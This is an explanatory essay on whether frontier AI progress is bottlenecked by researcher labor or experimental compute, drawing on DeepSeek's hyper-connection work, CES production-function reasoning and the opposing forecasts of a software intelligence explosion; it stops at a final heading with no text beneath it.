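# Is frontier AI progress limited by researcher labor or by experimental computing power?

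## How people and computing power combine in AI research

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek make their AI models more capable in two ways. They train each new model with more computing power, or compute, and they look for better methods, code and data that get more capability from the same amount of compute. This search has two main inputs, research labor and compute. Research labor is the thinking and engineering needed to propose and build changes, which people now share with AI systems. The search also needs compute because no one can reliably tell whether a change helps without training a model with it.

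Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether researcher labor or computing power limits AI progress. Some expect that ideas must eventually be tested in large, expensive runs, so the supply of chips determines the pace of progress however many researchers there are. Others expect that more and better researchers could get far more out of the same chips by choosing and designing better tests. The answer matters because AI systems can multiply research labor far faster than manufacturers can build chips. AI progress could speed up sharply as AI systems take over research work if labor is the limit, but most of the extra labor would add little if computing power is.

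### One change, from proposal to frontier run

Leading AI companies publish little about how particular improvements reached their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception. Its papers describe most of the steps by which one architectural change reached its models.

The change concerns the links between layers. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which goes back to networks of 2016, each layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's result to the incoming signal instead of replacing it: x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l), where x_l is the signal going into layer l and F is the layer's computation. This lets the output of an early layer reach a late layer intact, which keeps the training of very deep networks stable. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which widen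 this single channel into several parallel ones (four, for instance) and let the model learn how to mix them. This adds almost no arithmetic to a training run, because the layers stay the same size. Working out the equations takes labor and hardly any compute.

The next step is to write code and run preliminary tests. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek switched on the three learned parts of the design one after another and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Mixing between the channels alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the other two parts brought the total reduction to 0.027. People have to write the code for such tests, run it and interpret the results. The tests also use some compute, though usually little compared with training a released model.

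The trouble appeared in a larger test, when the loss of a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) suddenly jumped at around step 12,000. Xie and colleagues traced the jump to the mixing matrices. The matrices of successive layers multiply together, and nothing in the original design limited their product. At its peak, the product amplified the signal about 3,000-fold, whereas in a stable network this factor would stay near 1. A gain of 14 percent per layer compounds to roughly 2,600-fold after sixty layers. A project starts to need large amounts of compute when it runs tests of this size.

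The repair again took mostly researcher labor. The group required every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix can only average the channels, so it cannot amplify the signal. The product of two such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The group enforced the condition during training with a procedure that Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967, which alternately rescales rows and columns until both sum to 1.

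A second problem was memory. The new design needed barely any more arithmetic, but with four channels, a chip had to read about ten times as many numbers as before, and write thirteen times as many, to maintain the signal between layers. Engineers rewrote low-level code so that chips could perform several operations in one pass, recompute some intermediate values instead of storing them, and exchange data while calculating. After these changes, the new design added 6.7 percent to training time.

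DeepSeek then put the design into a flagship model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, which the company trained on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that run took about 10^25 operations. The model also had a new attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, and a new optimizer, which adjusts the parameters. The final run therefore tested several changes at once, and a fault in any of them could have spoiled it. This last step takes far more computing power than everything before it, while the labor consists of fitting the pieces together and watching the run.

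Either side of the dispute could cite this case. The instability appeared in a 27-billion-parameter run, which supports the view that large tests are indispensable. But the cause is visible in the equations, and a researcher with more foresight might have imposed the constraint in 2024 without any failed run. The case also describes only a success and omits the ideas that DeepSeek tried and dropped, which presumably took labor and compute too.

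Other accounts describe much the same sequence. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and integrate what works into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sorts more than sixty tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Almost all experimental compute goes into the running phase, while the other phases are mostly labor.

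Labor also affects how far compute goes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists typical tasks in AI research. Research scientists' tasks include choosing among ideas and allocating compute, and research engineers' tasks include watching experiments for crashes and finding efficiency gains. Poorly chosen experiments and crashed runs waste compute, so better researchers and engineers can get more out of a company's compute even without new ideas.

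### Training, experimental and inference compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods, code or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed for a given level of capability halves. As a simple gauge, they use the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

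Training compute here means the computing power used in the final training run of a released model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Experimental compute is what a company uses to test ideas, as in DeepSeek's preliminary comparisons and its unstable 27-billion-parameter run. Inference compute runs existing models, whether they are answering customers or doing research inside the company.

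Experimental compute is the kind that might hold back research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that people who speak of "compute" most often mean training compute, because scaling laws (regularities that link a model's size and training to its performance) tie it to capability. A company could double its stock of chips without helping its researchers if the next training run used all the new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, defined as all runs that did not directly shape a released model, and 10 percent went to final training runs.

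Inference compute makes labor and compute harder to separate, because it can run AI systems that do researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a future AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. They write total research labor as H + A·K_inf/c, where H is human labor, A is algorithmic efficiency, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute that one AI researcher would initially need. The second term is the number of copies of the AI system a company can run. It grows when the company buys chips, and it can grow without new chips if A improves.

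Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organization (models that carry out tasks on their own) put in less total working time than the staff did. By mid-August, they put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By comparison, the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of frontier companies two- to threefold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. However, an agent's workday is not yet equivalent to a researcher's. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) of AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

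Companies can quickly move chips between uses. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the following week the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Increased allocations to other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A company can therefore choose to increase its experimental compute by taking chips from training or from serving customers, but only up to the number of chips it has.

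The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may be a better measure than its raw compute, because tests may be informative only when they are close in size to the largest current training runs. Whitfill and Wu express this number as x·K_res/K_tra, where K_res is experimental compute, K_tra is training compute, and x reflects how well small tests predict large ones. If the two amounts of compute are equal, the company can run one experiment when only full-size tests are informative, or a thousand when tests a thousandth of the size are just as reliable. By this measure, a company that triples both its experimental compute and the size of its training runs can run no more experiments than before.

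### What makes an input a bottleneck

Here, a bottleneck is an input whose increase would speed up progress much more than the same percentage increase in the other input. Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in one input while the others stay the same. Suppose that 1 percent more experimental compute would raise the pace of algorithmic progress by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more labor would raise it by 0.2 percent. Compute would then be the bottleneck, whereas neither input would be if each raised the pace by 0.5 percent. Other inputs could also be bottlenecks, and Cunningham and colleagues discuss data, training compute and inference compute as candidates.

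If a company can buy chips and hire researchers freely, its research budget indicates how much each input contributes to progress. The company will shift its spending until the last dollar brings the same progress whether it goes to chips or to salaries. Each input's share of the budget then matches its share of the total effect, so a large share for compute means that a little more compute would help a lot. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. But chips can sell out and good researchers can be hard to hire, in which case spending reflects what was available as much as what was useful.

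Even a perfectly chosen budget shows only how small changes in labor or compute would affect a company's progress. With millions of AI researchers, labor could grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold while experimental compute hardly grows. At first, the extra labor might help a great deal, as researchers plan tests better and fix wasteful code. After that, its value could fall away or hold up for a long time, depending on how well labor can replace compute once labor is plentiful.

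### Substitutes, complements and the CES formula

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If salaries rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. The two inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1, because one can largely take the place of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, because each loses much of its value without the other. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, so an extra researcher without extra compute contributes nothing.

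Economists usually put this into a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the formula to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is research labor and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) is another way to express σ, with negative values meaning that compute and labor are complements and positive values meaning that they are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu use the same function to calculate effective research effort, and add separate terms for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work.

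If α = 0.5 and both inputs are measured so that today's amounts equal 1, today's pace is also 1. With compute held at K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, which makes the inputs mild complements (σ is about 0.83), the formula reduces to Y = (0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2))^(−5). Ten times the labor gives a pace of about 2.8, a hundred times gives 6, and a thousand times gives a little over 10. As L grows further, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. More labor alone therefore cannot push the pace above 32 times today's, though doubling compute would double that ceiling.

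Other values of ρ give very different results from the same starting point:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labor | With 100× | With 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

With ρ = −1, ten times the labor already brings the pace close to its maximum, and adding more labor after that adds little. The case ρ = 0 is called Cobb-Douglas. The formula becomes Y = K^α·L^(1−α), which in this example is the square root of L, so the pace rises without limit as labor grows, but each further gain takes more labor than the last. In the last row, labor and computing power are genuine substitutes.

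In all four rows, 1 percent more of either labor or compute would raise today's pace by 0.5 percent, and a company free to buy both would split its research budget evenly between them. By the definition above, neither input is a bottleneck at the start, and the rows diverge only as labor grows. With ρ = −0.2, a thousand times the labor, and the same compute, doubling compute would raise the pace by 73 percent, while doubling labor again would raise it by only 14 percent, so compute has become the bottleneck.

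Research labor, represented by the single variable L, consists of many tasks, and AI systems are better at some than at others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats these tasks as complements to one another and assumes that only humans can do a certain share of them, which shrinks as AI improves. While that share is large, research could stall for lack of human judgment, even with abundant AI labor and unused computing power. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing part of its own researchers' effort.

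The formula also shows why ρ is hard to estimate from experience. With ten times today's labor, the pace is 2.8 if ρ is −0.2, 3.0 if it is −0.1, and 3.2 if it is 0. Measurements of research output are far too imprecise to distinguish these values. Yet if the formula holds far outside the conditions in which it has been tested, which is disputed, the corresponding ceilings on the pace are 32, 1,024 and no ceiling.

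## The case that experimental compute is the limit

Nobody has a good measurement of how well labor can replace compute in AI research, so people who see compute as the limit argue mostly from how the research works. Two of them, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, studied the question at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded, and then left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, states the case most firmly, claiming that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for their experiments. The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in 2026 using a different argument.

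All of them doubt that there will soon be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This doubt predates today's research agents. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argued that AI systems would find it much harder to race ahead of the rest of the world if progress depended mostly on compute and less on innovative talent.

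### Why extra researchers would wait for chips

Researchers at AI companies already have long lists of changes they want to try, the argument goes, and many changes that should work do not. Inference Magazine cites an interview in which Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, said the hard part was paring down the list. An AI system that proposed more ideas of the same quality would only make the list longer.

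Researchers cannot reliably rule out ideas by thinking alone. Forethought describes the consequence fairly, though it does not find the overall argument convincing. Better researchers can cut waste from their experiments, but once they have removed all of it, the number of experiments depends on the number of chips. Progress would then slow, because the easy discoveries come first and each later one takes more experiments than the last.

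The argument also holds that experiments must get bigger as the largest training runs grow, because what counts is the size of a test relative to the largest run. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that most of the important innovations take experimental compute to discover and then work only at large scale. Inference Magazine expects companies to test every improvement at a series of sizes, up to something close to the largest training run. If experiments stayed the same size, the shortage would ease as algorithms improved, since a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. Dwarkesh Patel raised this point with Erdil and Besiroglu in *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), noting that a training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had become much cheaper. But a test that was near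 the frontier in 2023 is small now, so on this view greater efficiency does not relieve the shortage.

Forethought notes that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, so smaller tests must have contributed to it. The premise that innovations need large tests therefore holds only for some innovations.

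Chips accumulate slowly compared with AI labor. A new factory for advanced chips takes three to five years to build. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the agents' work by what it would cost at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Over a year, monthly doubling would increase that work 4,000-fold, while the stock of chips would grow about 3.3-fold. The doubling cannot last long unless OpenAI takes chips from other uses.

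AI systems doing research would compete for chips with the experiments they are supposed to speed up. Inference Magazine guesses that a company spends about 60 percent of its compute on serving customers, 20 percent on its largest training run, 10 percent on experiments and the rest on things like safety research. By this argument, if an AI system's ideas were only as good as those of the best people, the company should run no copies of it, because the chips would be better used to test the ideas people already have. That forecast has held up poorly for research agents in general, since OpenAI uses them so heavily that it evidently thinks they are worth the chips. Whether they are worth running for their ideas is still an open question, because people at OpenAI continue to set the priorities.

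In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argues that if compute and labor are complements, an acceleration driven by software lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that with a value that low, a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

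In the CES formula with equal weights, that elasticity (a ρ of about −0.4) gives a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace. But a car factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so these figures are weak evidence about AI research. They show that complementarity is common in the economy, but not how strong it is in an AI company.

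### How confident the proponents are

Erdil is less sure of the conclusion than Inference Magazine. In April 2025 he called his arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not. Overall, he saw about a 10 percent chance that at some point in the next decade algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He thinks explosive growth will be plausible later, once AI has automated much of the economy and the supply of chips and data can grow along with research effort.

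Besiroglu's view depends on timing. He told Patel that a software intelligence explosion would be quite likely if AI came to match people at nearly all tasks as early as 2027. Companies would not have had time to add very much compute by then, so software improvements would have to account for a great deal of the progress.

Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers points for both sides. Some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. But those analyses also left out scale-dependent innovations, which save more training compute as training runs grow. If a few such innovations account for much of the past gain in efficiency, then some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually came from using more compute.

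### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. The loop sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to another at least as large. Naam estimates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger for that to happen, even if AI systems did all the research.

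*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports one of the figures behind this estimate: token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only about 60 percent. On average, each doubling of tokens came with only about 7 percent more experiments.

A company with no spare chips would show this pattern, but so would one whose agents spent most of their tokens checking code, or one that moved to fewer, larger experiments. A count of experiments also misses any gain from preparing each one better. OpenAI reports that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects progress to speed up by less than such measurements suggest because research has many potential bottlenecks. The figures show that tokens are a poor measure of useful research labor, but they do not show that limited compute is the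 reason.

Most of Naam's case concerns diminishing returns in general. Training and longer thinking both take exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace, and Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current rate of progress. In his October essay, Naam adds that many agents working in parallel can solve problems sooner, but that the gain is much smaller on harder problems. That would hold back AI labor even in a company with unlimited chips. Naam therefore agrees with Erdil that an explosion is unlikely soon, but attributes less of this to compute. He still held this view in October 2026, and called the estimate tentative. In September he had noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

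### Algorithms and hardware have advanced together

Besiroglu also cites historical evidence in the interview with Patel. Conventional software has become about 30 percent more efficient each year, roughly as fast as hardware has improved. AI followed the same pattern until the deep learning era, when algorithmic progress sped up at about the same time as growth in compute. The advances have also tended to come from companies with many chips rather than from universities or small institutes.

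Several of the best-known advances are ways to use hardware better. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, lets chips process the words of a text in parallel. FlashAttention reorganizes part of the transformer's calculation to run faster on the same chip, and the Chinchilla scaling law shows how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that better hardware may contribute to algorithmic progress more generally by letting researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient.

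Patel objected that compute and algorithms could rise together without one causing the other. Causation might also run backward, since better algorithms make chips more worth buying, or money might drive both. As investment in AI grew, companies hired more researchers and bought more chips, and the companies with the most chips could also attract the best people. Hardware-related innovations are ambiguous too. A shortage of computing power gave people a reason to develop FlashAttention, but they responded by using research labor to get more out of the chips they had.

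Patel's other example was OpenAI, which at first overtook Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that labor and compute are complements, and either can be the bottleneck. Better people will greatly help a badly run company that wastes its chips. But an army of only a hundred soldiers will not get very far, even with excellent leadership. OpenAI's early success shows that a good team can beat a rival with more chips, but it doesn't show what would happen if labor grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

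Measuring complementarity requires cases in which one input grew far more than the other, and these are rare. Besiroglu says that some AI companies give their pretraining teams (which do the initial training on large amounts of data) different amounts of staff and compute, but the companies have published no comparisons. Patel mentioned a survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make a third of their usual progress. Erdil replied that one researcher who is short of compute still benefits from what everyone else discovers with theirs. Epoch AI's best data on software progress, from the chess program Stockfish, do not separate the two inputs either, because research effort is measured by the number of tests, and each test required both a developer's proposed change and computer time.

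### Why companies still pay so much for researchers

Inference Magazine argues that AI companies can have more ideas than they can test and still compete hard for people. Experimental clusters cost billions of dollars, far more than any one researcher's salary, so leaving chips idle is an expensive mistake. If researchers have too few ideas to fill the cluster, the company should hire more researchers, and if they have ideas but no time to build them, it should hire engineers. A well-run company would keep hiring until its chips were always busy, and compute would then be the limit.

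This reasoning has a gap, because a full cluster shows only that the company has enough people to keep its chips busy. The chips could be running poor experiments, and other people might have learned more from the same chips.

Very high pay for a few researchers is consistent with a shortage of chips. Every new researcher needs compute, which the company has to take from someone else. Inference Magazine therefore suggests that a company might do best to give most of its compute to a very small number of talented scientists and have most of the others work on making those scientists more efficient. Suppose one scientist directs $1 billion worth of experiments and gets 10 percent more out of them than the next-best candidate would. Hiring that scientist is then worth as much as another $100 million of compute. This explains why another average researcher adds little, but it also weakens the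 case that compute is the limit, because it relies on better researchers achieving more with the same chips.

### Whether better judgment could replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu also point out that labor might replace some experiments through more careful design and selection. Suppose that one experiment in twenty leads to a usable improvement. Researchers who chose well enough for one in five to succeed would get four times as many improvements from the same chips, and perfect foresight would give them twenty times as many. The high failure rate makes experiments seem indispensable, but it also means that better judgment could save a lot of compute.

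Inference Magazine doubts that much of this gain is available. The most important decisions are about which changes to test at large scale, and the evidence for them is poor because a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one. Some of the world's smartest people, with decades of experience, already make these decisions. They may be right nearly as often as anyone could be, in which case greater intelligence would add little. The magazine doesn't measure how often they are right, so this is a guess.

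The magazine also says its argument would fail if AI systems could predict the results of experiments much better than people can. Prediction takes no experimental compute, so such systems could raise research output dramatically with the same number of tests. The magazine expects these systems to exist eventually, but it expects companies to adopt them slowly. It is hard to tell whether a system's ideas are slightly better or slightly worse than those of the best researchers, and a company that guessed wrong would fall behind its competitors.

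People develop this kind of judgment partly by running many experiments, so a shortage of compute also limits how fast they can learn it. AI systems might learn it another way, because AI companies could train them on exact records of past experiments, including unpublished failures. But those records only cover experiments up to the largest size the companies have run, so someone may still have to test whether a change behaves differently at the next size up.

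## The case that research labor is the limit

The main replies to the compute argument come from Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, and from Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who study how automation could change the pace of AI research. All three accept that research needs experiments and that more chips would help. They disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about how much more a company could learn from its existing chips if it had far more researchers, or much faster or better ones.

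### Scarce today or useful in abundance

The strong version of their case is that labor is already the scarcer input, so 1 percent more labor would speed up progress more than 1 percent more compute. The weaker version is that labor can keep replacing compute once AI systems make labor abundant. Neither claim implies the other. For example, if labor accounts for 80 percent of the combined effect of labor and compute today but σ is only 0.5, then by the CES formula even unlimited labor would raise the pace of progress at most fivefold with compute held fixed.

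Davidson defends only the weaker version. He gives labor and compute equal weight, because companies pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more chips.

Lifland's numbers come closer to supporting the strong version. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to their scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that frontier researchers with a tenth of their compute would still work at 40 percent of their current pace. In a Cobb-Douglas formula where doubling both inputs doubles the pace, this means that 1 percent more compute adds about 0.4 percent to the pace and 1 percent more labor adds about 0.6 percent. The evidence for this estimate is weak. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 60 percent in an informal poll, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because frontier work relies more on compute. Even if the estimate is right, labor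 is only slightly scarcer than compute. The strong version has little support, but a software intelligence explosion depends on the weaker one.

### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They still guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, because so much labor could make better use of the chips.

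Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to break such a speedup into parts. They began with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that builds and runs experiments while people still choose them. The company has 30 times as many of these agents as researchers, and each one codes 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

Near-instant coding would let the company move its chips to whichever project mattered most. Today, a team that got all of the compute instead of a fifth of it might go only 1.5 times as fast, because it often couldn't write code quickly enough to put the chips to good use. With near-instant coding, the team could go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility would make research overall 1.5 to 3 times as fast. The gain depends on one project being worth much more than the projects it displaces. One view in the Forethought interviews was that companies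 already use their chips so efficiently, especially in large experiments, that better allocation would add little.

Checking code before each run would prevent some wasted experiments. But companies usually try large experiments at small scale first, which removes most of the bugs before they can waste much computing power. The savings would therefore come mainly from small experiments, where the main input is often coding time. Reinforcement learning has more bugs than most areas, so it would benefit more. One interviewee also counted a badly framed question as a bug, since an experiment can run perfectly but test the wrong thing. Avoiding that would save much more, but it takes good scientific judgment as well as careful coding.

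Early stopping saves compute by ending runs once their results are clear. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. If a company could stop half of its experiments at the halfway point, it would save a quarter of its experimental compute, enough to run a third more experiments. However, some changes hurt at first and help later, so a company that stops runs too soon will throw away good ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that fewer bugs, early stopping and fuller use of the chips would together speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2.

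They give the same range for running smaller experiments. If coding took no time, researchers could run many more small tests and use the results to predict what happens at larger sizes. This fails when a method does nothing at small scale. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Choosing the test size carefully can reduce the problem, but no amount of labor can reveal an effect in a model too weak to show it. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in pretraining were scale-dependent, which could count for or against a software intelligence explosion depending on one's other assumptions.

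Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, which Davidson thinks fundamentally undermines the compute argument. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that by the time AI systems do all the research, training a model about as capable as GPT-4 might take a week on a hundred chips. But like smaller tests, such runs would reveal little about anything that appears only in the largest models of the day.

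Some research needs few experiments. Examples are theory, better prompts, and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work). One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, is limited more by a shortage of talent than of compute. Another would have most AI workers write training data for the next model, which would take few experiments but a great deal of inference compute.

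The CES formula treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, but Davidson argues that a company needs just one good route to better AI and, with such varied methods available, can choose the one that makes the best use of abundant labor. The argument that compute is the limit would then have to hold for every route. But the chosen route also has to keep producing gains. If scaffolding improved quickly for a year and then stalled, the company would have to return to methods that need large experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, leaves out any shift toward research that needs less compute, and Lifland cites this as one reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts.

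### Better choice of experiments

The largest potential gain is in what Lifland calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he estimates that unlimited coding labor would speed up research perhaps 15-fold before fixed compute and unchanged taste held it back. He therefore largely agrees with the compute side about coding. But he treats taste as a multiplier on the value of every experiment, so a company with five times better taste gets as much from its chips as a rival with five times as many.

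Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best employee and another where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the company with the better staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments. Since some employees at a real company are already that good, they count only a factor of 2.5 as a gain over today.

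How far taste could improve beyond the best people is much less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it could improve at least another thousandfold, because they see no sharp fall in returns near the top of the human range and no reason to think people are close to the limits of intelligence. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about even modest gains. One thought that a few experiments probably account for most of the value, in which case choosing better would help a lot. Another said that many people already choose very well, that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. If the second interviewee is right, a thousandfold improvement is impossible.

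The separate gains are also hard to combine. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their guesses for the superhuman coder and got a speedup of 5.8, close to the 5 they adopted. The same method gave 417 for an AI system that also chose experiments as well as the best human researcher. They considered that estimate too high and settled on 25, relying mostly on surveys. Similarly, the separate guesses from Forethought's interviewees multiplied to about 14, but their direct estimates averaged about 5. The gains probably overlap, since a company that chooses its experiments well has fewer bad ones to stop early. By December 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo had also become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before automating all of it.

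### The attack on the ceiling

Davidson thinks economists' estimates of ρ, which imply a fairly low ceiling on the pace of progress, are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labor many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones.

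Estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms at first cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but later find methods that suit the new mix. Davidson speculates that fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding the new methods takes experiments.

Davidson then estimates ρ by considering how much faster AI software could improve if trillions of the best possible researchers arrived tomorrow but had only today's chips. He finds a maximum speedup below 10 times implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The formula adds no evidence, because the value of ρ follows from his judgment about the maximum speedup. Someone who thought the maximum was 5 times could use the same formula to conclude that ρ is −0.43.

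Davidson expects a ρ in his preferred range to make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But with 1,000 times the labor, progress is already about three times faster at one end of that range than at the other. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, at some point, a year of software improvements without new hardware will achieve what would otherwise take at least 100,000 times the training compute.

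Greenblatt criticized the formula itself in a comment on Davidson's essay. He imagined AI companies with today's staff whose only computer was a man with an abacus. The formula treats labor and compute alike, so if these companies used their own situation as the starting point, with a ρ of about −0.4, they would calculate that modern chips could speed up their research only a few times over, which is absurd. Davidson answered that the formula needs a starting point where both inputs are useful. In the abacus world, an extra researcher would add almost nothing, so everyone would know that compute was the bottleneck. Today's companies plainly want both researchers and chips.

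The historical part of Greenblatt's comment is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, while labor on frontier AI had grown by only three or four. If the two inputs had been evenly balanced in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, labor would by now limit progress so severely that 1 percent more compute would raise the pace of progress by only about 0.02 percent. Companies would have little reason to keep buying chips for research. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula, so he moved his estimate of ρ closer to zero.

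A version of the compute argument could still hold if it counted near-frontier experiments instead of chips. Companies' total compute and their largest training runs have both grown enormously, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run has barely changed. Davidson guesses that it fell slightly over the decade, while labor grew about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. From a balanced start with ρ at −0.4, 1 percent more near-frontier experiments would now raise the pace by about 0.7 percent, and 1 percent more labor would raise it by about 0.3 percent. Both inputs would still be useful, as they seem to be, and companies would have to keep buying chips just to run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The choice between counting chips and counting near-frontier experiments matters a great deal, because Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions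 from the two methods with company data.

Greenblatt's comment also includes an objection to the version with near-frontier experiments. He imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If near-frontier experiments and labor are strong complements, the aliens should have almost no use for more compute, since they couldn't write the code for all the experiments their existing compute could run. Davidson doubts this, because the aliens could use more compute to run every test at full size or to let a program search through thousands of designs. He thinks this is probably the best argument against the version he proposed, though not a decisive one.

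### The slow corporation

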